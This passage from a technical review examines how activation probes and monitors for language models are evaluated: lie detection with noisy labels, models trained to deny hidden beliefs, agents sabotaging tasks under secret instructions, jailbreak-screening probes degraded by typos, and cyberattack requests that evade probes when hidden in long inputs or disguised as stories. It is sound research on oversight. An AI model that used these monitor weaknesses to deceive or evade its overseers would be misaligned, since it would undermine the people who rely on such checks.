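Smith and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They agree that falsehoods are easier to collect, but point out that researchers still have to know what the model believes. They also say it is unclear whether a line spoken in character counts as a falsehood. Part of the new dataset comes from MASK, so the roleplay objection still applies there, though the follow-up question may take the model out of its role.

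*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) instead counts a false claim as deception only after the model has shown that it knows the relevant fact. This excludes honest mistakes but addresses the third objection less well, because the model may no longer hold the belief once the prompt has changed.

A separate problem arises when the label records only what the researchers told the model to do. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often the label "instructed to deceive" agrees with "actually lied" when half of the examples have each instruction:

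agreement = ½ [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

If a model lies 5% of the time under the first instruction and 60% under the second, the label is right 77.5% of the time. A probe that perfectly distinguishes the two instructions would have an AUROC of 1 on these labels, but it would be wrong about whether the model lied in 22.5% of cases. In the paper's experiments, probes trained on such labels did not consistently rank the model's real lies above its honest answers. Natarajan and colleagues argue that such probes detect the intent to deceive, because changing the training facts made so little difference, but a probe that only detects the instruction would give the same result.

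### How wrong labels limit the score

Labeling errors can also make a good probe look bad. If a share a of the "lie" labels and a share b of the "honest" labels are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the probe's scores within each true class, then

measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − ½)

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of model lies, includes a dataset in which the model chooses wrong answers to questions about dangerous biology and computer security. Cooney and colleagues audited this dataset with an AI checker, which disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels, mainly because the original answer key seemed to be wrong. If the checker was always right, a perfect lie detector would have a measured AUROC of about 0.77. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes within this dataset that scored 0.75 and 0.82 at two layers of the Mistral model. Those scores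 may be close to the highest possible with these labels, though the comparison is loose because the audit covered answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

Even a few labeling errors matter when scores are near-perfect. If 0.74% of the labels in each class of a test set are wrong, a probe that perfectly separates the classes by their true labels gets an AUROC of only 0.993, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.5. Above that level, differences between probes reflect the labels more than the activations.

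### Identical denials

To collect lies that contradict a model's verified beliefs, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models, each with a hidden belief or habit. One version believes that the user is a woman, mentions this in its private reasoning, but denies knowing it when asked. They kept only the examples where the reasoning showed the belief. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks, such as translations into French that depend on the speaker's gender. In the newer Qwen model, the gender belief showed up in 78% of these tests on average.

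The original type of probe did much worse on these models. Its median AUROC fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A second probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie in the last message?", also had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the second probe retained more of the signal.

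The two probes' equal AUROCs of 0.75 suggest that they separate the two classes about equally well. That AUROC corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.68 with the best threshold and 0.54 with one that allows 1% false positives. The first probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is roughly what the stricter threshold should produce. The second probe's threshold was probably looser in practice, even though the researchers had set both to flag 1% of ordinary responses.

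Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a model's beliefs through its reasoning selects lies that are visible in that reasoning and favors monitors that read it. An AI judge with access to the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report much better results for probes in the same setting. Two of their test models deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one is lying. With the reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguishes the two cases, yet a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. On its own, this result could reflect some other difference between the two models. In another test, however, probes separated transcripts about a model's real hidden goal from transcripts about other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

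Several changes may explain the improvement. The training data were larger and more varied, and the best probe was a small transformer that read many tokens at six layers. The researchers also scored each response twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" filled in as the answer to a follow-up question, and used the difference. A suspicious scenario can raise a probe's score even when the response is honest, but if it raises both scores equally, the subtraction cancels the increase.

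The same method detected sabotage by agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. The negatives included the agents' earlier steps, when they had the instructions but hadn't yet acted on them. The method's AUROC was 0.987 (a d-prime of 3.1), compared with 0.977 (a d-prime of 2.8) for the best AI monitor that read only the agents' actions. On a second set of tasks with long runs, the researchers had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to avoid false positives. In real use, the people running a monitor may not know what to ask about.

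For the identical denials, the operating point is close to what the AUROC predicts. With a threshold set on data like its training data, the probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variances, an AUROC of 0.995 predicts 96% detection at that false-positive rate.

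## Typing errors: margins and small changes to the text

A probe that screens users' messages should classify a message the same way when the user mistypes a word. Margins on clean text can help predict whether it will, because an example far from the decision boundary has to move further before its classification changes. But the result also depends on how far typing errors move the example, which these margins don't measure.

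### Three typing errors per message

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish malicious messages, such as jailbreak attempts, from ordinary ones. Their 168,440 messages came from 29 public datasets. The main probe was linear and read the activations at the last token of the message. They trained it on clean text, then tested it on held-out messages in which ordinary typing errors had changed an average of 3.3 characters.

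| Test messages | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.998 | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| With typing errors | 0.9925 | 85.4% | 96.7% |

The AUROC hardly changed, but at 1% false positives the probe missed more than five times as many malicious messages. Both columns reflect roughly the same loss. If the scores are normal with equal variances, the two AUROCs correspond to d-primes of 4.1 and 3.4, which predict detection rates of 96% and 87%. Moving the threshold wouldn't recover the missed messages, because the 85.4% already uses a new threshold that flags 1% of the altered ordinary messages.

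The loss in detection depended heavily on which tokens the probe read. The table shows the change in detection at 1% false positives, in percentage points, for messages with a few typing errors and for a stress test with errors throughout the message.

| Probe | A few errors | Errors throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
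| Multilayer, average of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Multilayer, weighted average of all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Multilayer, highest values over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A typing error rotated the activation vector at the mistyped token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. A more powerful classifier didn't help, as a multilayer probe at the last token still lost 12.5 points. The loss shrank to 0.6 points when David and colleagues appended about 30 tokens of fixed text to each message and retrained the linear probe on the activations at the end of that text. They used the same model and layer as before, so the original loss reflects the activations at one token more than how robustly the model represents malicious intent.

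Changing the dataset hurt performance far more than typing errors did. When the researchers held out one dataset at a time, the average AUROC over the seven datasets that contain both classes was 0.814 for the linear probe and 0.918 for the best of the five. At 1% false positives, the linear probe detected 38.9% of malicious messages in clean text and 35.4% in text with a few typing errors. This 3.5-point drop looks small partly because the probe had already failed on some datasets. On the two where it still detected more than 80%, typing errors lowered detection by 8 and 11 points.

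Rewording may do much more harm than typing errors. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an honesty direction with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 (a d′ of about 4.9) on its original kind of data. On paraphrased questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 (a d′ of at most 0.3) in all five model architectures. However, replacing individual words lowered the AUROC as much as translating the questions into another language and back. That would be surprising if the rewording alone caused the drop, so some other difference between the two sets of questions may have contributed.

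### Verdicts can change while accuracy stays the same

Accuracy can't show which of a probe's verdicts change, because it stays the same if ten right verdicts become wrong and ten wrong ones become right. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, therefore compared verdicts one example at a time. The changes tested were much smaller than a typing error. They were the slight differences in activations that rounding causes when a server processes messages in batches of a different size or stores numbers in a different format.

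Khatri trained 768 probes to detect sentiment or spam in three models. For probes that read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of classifications differed between two runs. For probes that read the 20th token of the model's output, 2.76% differed, while accuracy changed by just 0.31 percentage points. The AUROC changed by at most 0.05 points. d-prime would probably not have shown these changes either, since it describes whole classes.

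Most of the verdict changes happened because rounding had led the model to write different words. At the 20th token, 12.9% of verdicts changed when the words differed and 0.15% when they matched. Khatri attributes the probes' stability to their margins and the changed verdicts to examples very close to the boundary. This is plausible, but Khatri infers the margins from accuracy rather than measuring them.

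### What to divide a margin by

Some researchers leave out the division by ‖w‖ and call the signed score, y(w · x + b), the "margin". This score can grow without the probe improving. Multiplying w and b by 10 turns a score of 2 into 20, and a predicted probability of 88% into one above 99.9999%, but changes no classifications. When a linear probe separates its training data perfectly, logistic regression can always reduce its training loss by making the weights larger. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, limits this growth, so weakening it raises the signed scores.

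Dividing by ‖w‖ removes this effect, but the resulting distance still grows with the activations and doesn't account for noise. If δ is the difference between the class means, the means are w · δ/‖w‖ apart along the probe's direction, and the average margin over two equally large classes is half of that. This margin is largest when w points along δ, so ranking directions by average margin always puts the difference-of-means direction first, however noisy it is.

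To predict whether a verdict will survive typing errors, we need to compare the distance with how far those errors move the score. Let C be the covariance matrix of the changes that typing errors cause in the activations, and suppose these changes average zero. The score then changes with a standard deviation of √(wᵀCw), and the relevant ratio is

r(x) = y (w · x + b) / √(wᵀCw)

Scaling up the weights or activations does not change the ratio r. If the changes in score are normally distributed, a correct verdict becomes wrong with probability Φ(−r). r divides by the spread in scores across versions of the same message, whereas d-prime divides by the spread across different messages in the same class.

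Suppose two probes detect different features in the same messages, and typing errors add variation that is independent of the original scores:

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 10 | 3 |
| Standard deviation between messages | 4 | 1.5 |
| d′ on clean text | 5 | 4 |
| Balanced accuracy on clean text | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| Standard deviation caused by typing errors | 8 | 1 |
| d′ with typing errors | 2.2 | 3.3 |
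| Balanced accuracy with typing errors | 86.8% | 95.2% |

Probe A has the larger margin, d-prime and accuracy on clean text, but it is less robust to typing errors. For a message at its class mean, r is 1.25 for probe A and 3 for probe B, so typing errors reverse about 11% of probe A's verdicts on such messages and 0.1% of probe B's. A researcher can measure, without labels, the spread that typing errors cause by scoring a clean and an altered version of each message and taking the standard deviation of the differences.

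For the linear probe in *Latent Undertow*, d-prime fell from 4.1 to 3.4. If typing errors only added spread, the added spread was about 0.6 times the original spread within each class. But the changes were uneven. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median change for malicious messages was almost zero, while one in twenty fell by 0.49 or more. This scale compresses differences near its ends, so some of the small changes may correspond to larger ones in the underlying score. David and colleagues don't report whether the messages that changed verdict had started near the boundary, so we can't tell whether margins would have predicted the errors.

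### Margins in learning theory

Much of the interest in margins comes from a puzzle about boosting, a method that trains many simple classifiers in sequence and combines them in a weighted vote. Each new classifier is trained with more emphasis on the examples that earlier ones misclassified. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, boosted decision trees on a letter-recognition dataset. Five trees together classified every training example correctly, yet adding more still reduced the test error, from 8.4% with five trees to 3.1% with 1,000.

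Their explanation was that the vote had become more decisive. They defined an example's margin as the weight of the votes for the correct label minus the weight of the votes for the most popular wrong one. The margins kept improving after training accuracy had reached its ceiling. The share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from 7.7% with five trees to zero with 100.

Schapire and colleagues also proved a bound on the test error. For two classes, m training examples, N possible base classifiers and any margin θ above zero, the following holds with probability at least 1 − q:

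test error ≤ share of training margins at or below θ + O(√[(log m · log N/θ² + log(1/q))/m])

The bound doesn't depend on the number of classifiers in the vote, which helps explain why adding trees need not cause overfitting. The proof uses the fact that when most margins are large, a simpler vote that approximates the original gives nearly the same classifications. This argument concerns small changes to the classifier, not to the examples. The researchers called the bound too loose for practical quantitative predictions.

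Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested the margin explanation of boosting with arc-gv, an algorithm that maximizes the smallest margin in the training data. Arc-gv produced larger minimum margins than ordinary boosting but had a higher test error, so Breiman concluded that the explanation was incomplete. The higher error may have been because arc-gv usually built much deeper trees, as *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010) describes. When Reyzin and Schapire limited every tree to two leaves in 2006, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but most of its margins were poor. *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory* (2019) later reported that improving the whole margin distribution at fixed complexity did not improve test performance. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025)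 refines the theoretical bounds further.

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, had more success with image classifiers. They trained 756 networks and used the margins of the training images to predict the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. In the networks they studied, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant changes the margins without changing any classification. They therefore divided each margin by the square root of the total variance of the layer's activations.

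They summarized the margins at four layers by their quartiles and typical extremes. The table shows how well these summaries accounted for the generalization gap, as an adjusted R²:

| Networks | Normalized margins | Raw margins | Normalized, best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

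Normalization helped only modestly in all three cases. Dividing by the total variance removes the units but, like Henry's S score, counts variation in directions irrelevant to the decision. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) found a similar relationship in 100 networks, where the area under the normalized margin distribution predicted relative test performance.

This work tried to predict a classifier's performance on new examples from the same source, using the margins of its training examples, and none of it studied probes. Typing errors change the examples themselves, and a margin measured on clean text doesn't account for that change. Data piling, in which all the training examples of a class get the same score, can also make training margins useless for a probe with more activation components than training examples.

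### Probes with the largest possible margin

A linear support vector machine is designed to keep even the closest examples away from the boundary, so it would be a good choice of probe if large margins protected verdicts against small changes. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) compared support vector machines with ordinary linear probes on frozen image and text models. They searched near each example's activations for a point that the probe would classify differently.

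Equally accurate probes could differ greatly in how often this search succeeded. On BERT's activations for film reviews, retraining the probe from different random starting weights left accuracy the same to two decimal places, but the share of examples the search could flip varied by 33 percentage points. Changing the regularization strength also changed the average distance to the boundary, with little effect on accuracy. As expected, the search flipped fewer examples when this distance was larger.

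Surprisingly, the probes most similar to the support vector machine tended to be easier to flip. On handwritten digits, the further a probe's average margin was from the support vector machine's, the less often the search flipped its decision (correlation −0.97). Gemou and colleagues count easy flips as a benefit because they want to explain decisions by showing what would change them, but easy flips would be a weakness in a monitor.

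One possible explanation is that a support vector machine depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, while the flip rate depends on all the examples. Maximizing the smallest margin can reduce the average margin. The search procedure may also have contributed. The length of each step was proportional to the probe's weights, so a strongly regularized probe could be harder to flip within the allowed number of steps even if its boundary was equally close. Unlike ordinary typing errors, the search was also designed to push activations toward another class.

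### A proposal: accuracy as a psychometric curve

Psychologists often test perception at several levels of difficulty and plot the proportion of correct answers against the strength of the stimulus, which gives a psychometric curve. Researchers could do the same for a probe by plotting its accuracy against the amount of harmless change in the text, though this is not an established way to measure feature strength.

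In the simplest model, each unit of change adds an independent variance τ² to the scores. After n units,

balanced accuracy = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / (2√(σ² + nτ²)) )

If the typing errors in the example of probes A and B count as one unit of noise, probe A's accuracy falls to 75% at 3.2 units and probe B's at 17.5. Probe A is more accurate below 0.17 units and probe B above it, so no single measurement on clean text can rank them correctly for every amount of noise.

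Reblitz-Richardson's critical noise is one point on a related curve, but it is measured by adding random noise directly to the activations. Real typing errors may move the activations much further in some directions than in others.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, came closer to the proposal by altering text. They added typing errors of increasing intensity to true and false statements, or changed the statements in other ways, and plotted AUROC against perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original version of one dataset, but AUROC fell as perplexity rose. Questions on high-school world history were easy to separate in their original form and became much harder to separate after small changes, while separation declined less for questions on sociology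 and marketing. Separation on clean text was therefore a poor predictor of robustness for at least some topics.

However, perplexity doesn't reliably measure every kind of change. Translation into French or Spanish sharply lowered the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity. Haller and colleagues also trained new probes on each altered version of the text, so their curves show whether a new probe could still detect truth, not whether an existing one would still work. Plotting results for both new and existing probes would distinguish these cases, much as Stacey and colleagues did across datasets.

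The changes also have to preserve the meaning of the text. David and colleagues asked an AI judge to compare models' responses to clean and altered prompts. The judge found that the models had understood the request the same way in 94.6% of 594 pairs, but the responses were equivalent in only 76.6%. Beyond some level of noise, a curve may fall because the message has become hard to understand.

To test the proposal, researchers could choose many features that probes detect about equally well on clean text, measure each feature's curve using typing errors alone, and then see which of the probes' verdicts change after paraphrasing or translation. The curves would be useful if they predicted these changes better than d-prime and average margin on clean text. If the features that withstand typing errors differ from those that withstand paraphrasing, each kind of change would need its own curve,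 and none of the curves would help much with unanticipated changes.

Testing whether margins predict individual verdicts would be easier. Researchers could estimate the spread caused by typing errors on one set of messages, group a second set by r, and check whether the share of reversed verdicts in each group is close to Φ(−r). The test requires only probe scores for clean and altered versions of the same messages, which David and colleagues have already computed.

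## Monitors that may raise few false alarms

Every message that scores above a deployed monitor's threshold leads to a refused request, a call to a classifier that uses more compute, or a few minutes of human review. Since most messages are harmless, false positives cause most of these refusals, calls and reviews.

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones. A million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is about 105 false alarms for every correct one. In general,

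false alarms per correct alarm = (false-positive rate / true-positive rate) × (harmless share / harmful share)

For the monitor to raise only one false alarm per correct alarm at the same detection rate, its false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.0095%. If scores are normal with equal variances, d′ has to rise from 4.0 to 5.4, while the AUROC rises only from 0.9975 to 0.9999. A monitor that never raises an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.99%, higher than the original probe's 99.0%.

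### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They had GPT-4o generate pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then write messages that people in those situations might send. They removed messages that were ambiguous or could be classified from single words, which left about 8,000 training examples. The six test datasets came from other sources, including real chatbot conversations and medical notes. GPT-4o labeled these too, and half the examples in each dataset were high-stakes.

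All the probes read layer 31 of 80 but combined the tokens differently. Some used only the last token, the average over all tokens, or the highest token score. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily:

score = Σ aⱼ (v · xⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σ exp(q · xₖ)

Here xⱼ is the activation vector at token j, and the probe learns q, which sets the weights, and v, which scores the tokens. Probes that used every token did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

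The attention probe's AUROC averaged 0.916 over the six datasets, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.95 and a predicted detection rate of 35% at 1% false positives. The best probe detected 43%, and the best language-model classifier 55%. If 1 real conversation in 100 were high-stakes, the best probe would raise about 2.3 false alarms for each correct one, and at 1 in 10,000 it would raise about 230. In one simple error, the probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without the word "emergency".

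McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such probes can't work alone where false positives directly affect users. They suggest using the probes as a first filter, where a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% might be acceptable.

### Attacks hidden in long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The task is difficult because security professionals ask many harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Gemini also accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens, while they trained most of their probes only on short inputs. To test the probes on long inputs, they put a harmful request before, after or between large collections of code.

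The table shows error rates at thresholds chosen on short inputs. The last row is a language model with a classification prompt.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
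| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging fails because a 100-token request in a 900,000-token input gets only 1/9,000 of the weight. Attention has the same problem, but in longer inputs. Suppose each token in the harmful request gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless token. The request then has 91% of the total weight in a 10,000-token input, but only 10% in a 900,000-token input.

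Taking the highest score prevents this dilution but creates false positives, because the maximum of many noisy scores rises as the number of scores grows. For independent normal scores, the expected maximum is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean with 1,000 tokens and 4.9 with 900,000. A threshold that suits short inputs is therefore too low for long ones.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Harmless code outside that window can't dilute the score, and a single noisy token has less influence than it would on a plain maximum. Training the attention probe directly on long inputs worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute. Since these probes all read the same layer, the linear probe's 99% miss rate is very weak evidence of how strongly Gemini represents the attack.

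The researchers used a weighted average of error rates to choose thresholds and compare methods. Their formula gives a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false positives on harmless security questions. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic. However, the published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, which lowers that figure to about 400. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's overall error would be 4.2% instead of 2.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's would be 3.1% instead of 2.0%.

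The separate rates are more informative than either total. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. If 1 request in 10,000 is a short, undisguised attack, that is about 77 false alarms for each correct alarm. The probe also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories.

### Adding a language model as a second check

Both groups paired a probe, which needs little compute, with a language model that checks only some of the inputs. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe score, used the probe's classification outside them, and sent everything in between to the language model. To find the thresholds, they started by sending every input to the language model. They then repeatedly moved the lowest-scoring or highest-scoring inputs back to the probe, each time choosing the end that added less error per language model call avoided. Sending about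 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

McKenzie and colleagues sent a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B the inputs whose probe scores were closest to the median. Having it check 40% of inputs gave the same AUROC as using it alone on all of them. They don't recommend this rule for deployment, and it would work badly when positives are rare. The median lies between the classes in a balanced test set, but if 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, the median input is a typical harmless one.

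For rare harms, it makes more sense to check the requests with the highest scores. Suppose the probe sends 98% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones to a language model, which flags 95% of the harmful and 1% of the harmless requests it receives. If the two classifiers make independent errors, together they detect 93% of harmful requests and flag 0.05% of harmless ones, or about 5 false alarms per correct one. If the harmless requests the probe sends on are harder than average to classify, and the language model flags 10% of them, there are about 54 false alarms per correct one.

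### Thresholds certified for 5% and 10%

A monitor's false-positive rate in use can differ from the rate its designers intended. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used one set of harmless examples to choose thresholds that would, with 95% confidence, keep the true false-positive rate to at most 5% or 10%, and then tested them on new data. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 detected 64% of positives at the 5% threshold and 74% at the 10% threshold. If scores were normally distributed with equal variances, a monitor with that AUROC would detect 78% of positives at a 5% false-positive rate and 87% at 10%.

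The AUROC and the detection rates are comparable in that both treat a single input as the unit. But the actual false-positive rates were much lower than 5% and 10%, so the table compares detection with the normal prediction at the actual rates. It also includes a monitor that predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request.

| Target | AUROC | Intended false-positive limit | Actual rate | Detection | Normal prediction at actual rate |
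|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.957 | 5% | 0.7% | 64% | 48% |
| High stakes | 0.957 | 10% | 2.3% | 74% | 67% |
| Refusal | 0.935 | 5% | 2.4% | 72% | 57% |
| Refusal | 0.935 | 10% | 9.1% | 78% | 79% |

Detection on the high-stakes data was therefore higher than the AUROC predicts. This is uncertain, because the actual false alarm rates are consistent with just 2 and 7 false alarms among 302 low-stakes inputs. The 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 302 is about 0.1% to 2.4%, and at a false alarm rate of 2.4% the predicted detection rate would be 67%.

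These monitors also combined a probe with features of the text. On the high-stakes data, the probe alone had an AUROC of 0.945 and detected 50% and 65% at the two thresholds.

The most striking result in Gao's study does mix units of analysis. A monitor that predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 positive cases at the 5% threshold. The AUROC compares single attempts, whereas each case consists of ten attempts at the same task, and the threshold limits how often at least one safe attempt in a case raises an alarm. A similar probe had an AUROC of only 0.80 over whole cases and detected 2 of the 38.

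As in the AgentDecept benchmark, the unit matters because false alarms can accumulate over a task. If a monitor checks a harmless task n times with an independent false-positive rate f, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the false alarm rate per check, f, is 5% and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Keeping that chance at 1% over twenty checks requires an f of about 0.05%. Checks within a task are probably not independent, which would make the chance grow more slowly, so it is safer to measure the false alarm rate per task directly.

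A high AUROC can also be the wrong target in training. In an exploratory test on the refusal data, Gao trained a monitor to rank well only at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. With a version designed for the 5% threshold, detection fell from 72% to 57%, so the method isn't a reliable improvement.

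### When only some positives carry the signal

Probes with similar AUROCs can have very different detection rates. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports both measures for probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table adds the detection rate that each AUROC would imply if the scores were normally distributed with equal variances.

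| Test data | Probe | AUROC | Predicted detection at 1% false positives | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, familiar | Difference of means, all tokens | 0.962 | 57% | 40% |
| High stakes, familiar | Logistic regression, last token | 0.968 | 61% | 68% |
| High stakes, familiar | Attention | 0.996 | 92% | 94% |
| High stakes, real conversations | Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.774 | 10% | 5% |
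| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | 25% | 20% |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Attention | 0.861 | 21% | 5% |

Sampling error probably explains part of the gap between 40% and 68%. The familiar high-stakes data contained 500 negatives, so the threshold for 1% false positives depends on about five of them. But AUROC can fail to predict detection even without sampling error.

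Suppose half of the harmful inputs carry a strong signal with d′ = 6, and the other half look just like harmless ones. A random positive from the strong half almost always outscores a random negative, and one from the other half does so 50% of the time. If a share p of positives carries the signal,

AUROC = p Φ(d′/√2) + (1 − p)/2

true-positive rate at 1% false positives = p Φ(d′ − 2.326) + 0.01 (1 − p)

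With p = 0.5 and d′ = 6, the AUROC is 0.75 and the detection rate is about 50%. A uniform weak signal with d′ = 0.95 gives the same AUROC but a detection rate of only about 9%.

| False-positive rate | Strong signal in half of positives | Weak signal in all positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 55% | 37% |
| 50% | 75% | 83% |

d-prime doesn't solve the problem. The gap between the class means in the mixed case is 3, and the positives' standard deviation is 3.2 compared with 1 for the negatives, so d′ is 1.28. The usual conversion then predicts 15% detection at 1% false positives. A histogram would show the two groups of positives immediately.

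Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, derive a related formula for probes that detect demographic information in text. In their model, a share α of inputs in both classes contains a demographic marker, and the unmarked inputs lie halfway between the two marked groups. If s is the d-prime between the marked groups, the best possible AUROC is

α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

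The three terms cover pairs in which both inputs, one input or neither input is marked. With α = 0.5 and s = 6, the AUROC is 0.87 rather than 0.75, because half of the negatives now carry a signal too. Diluting only the positives is more realistic for most safety monitors, since a harmless request has no marker of harmlessness. Hai and Li's formula matched simulated data to within 0.006. They point out that the limit it describes applies to nonlinear probes as much as linear ones, since no classifier can find a signal that an input doesn't contain.

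Gao's refusal monitor may be an example of such a mixture. When its actual false-positive rate rose from 2.4% to 9.1%, detection rose by only 6 points, while the normal model predicts a rise of 22. We would expect this if roughly 70% of refusals are easy to predict and most of the others are very difficult, although Gao doesn't test this explanation.

If every harmful message carries a weak signal, a monitor can improve detection by averaging the scores of several messages from the same user. Averaging n independent scores multiplies d′ by √n, so averaging 16 raises d′ from 0.95 to 3.8 and detection at 1% false positives from 9% to 93%. Averaging doesn't help if the missed positives are a distinct kind of attack that the probe doesn't recognize and the user sends only that kind. An attacker who discovers that kind can keep using it. Researchers should therefore report detection separately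 for each type of harm.

The negatives can also be a mixture, with the opposite effect on detection. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, an answer counts as sycophantic if the model agrees with a false claim, and 29% of the negatives are answers that agree with a true one. Suppose a probe detects only agreement. It ranks positives above the 71% of negatives that disagree but can't distinguish them from the other 29%, so its AUROC is 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. At a 1% false positive rate, it can flag only 3.4% of the agreeing negatives, and therefore only 3.4% of the positives.

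On arithmetic, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.861 and detected 5% of positives, which is very close to this if the arithmetic data has a similar share of agreeing negatives. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge they did not check whether their probes only detect agreement. On familiar topics, the same type of probe detected 86% of positives at 1% false positives, which an agreement detector could not do.

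### How many harmless examples a low rate requires

Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% takes far more negatives than estimating an AUROC, because the result at that rate depends only on the highest-scoring negatives. One of McKenzie and colleagues' test sets contained 86 conversations, half of them low-stakes. With those 43 as negatives, a single false positive is a rate of 2.3%, so detection "at 1%" means detection with no false positives. Bajwa and Poesio do not report the detection rate for any dataset with fewer than 100 negatives.

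The minimum for a certified threshold is easy to derive. Put the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless examples. Its true false-positive rate can exceed α only if all m examples score below the level that a share α of harmless inputs exceeds. The probability of this is (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95% confidence it has to be at most 0.05, so

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

| False-positive limit | Minimum negatives to certify it | Negatives to estimate a rate at that limit to within a fifth |
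|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 1,800 |
| 1% | 299 | about 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 960,000 |

The last column uses 95% confidence intervals based on the ordinary standard error of a proportion. With a 1% limit, for example, it gives the number needed for an interval from 0.8% to 1.2%.

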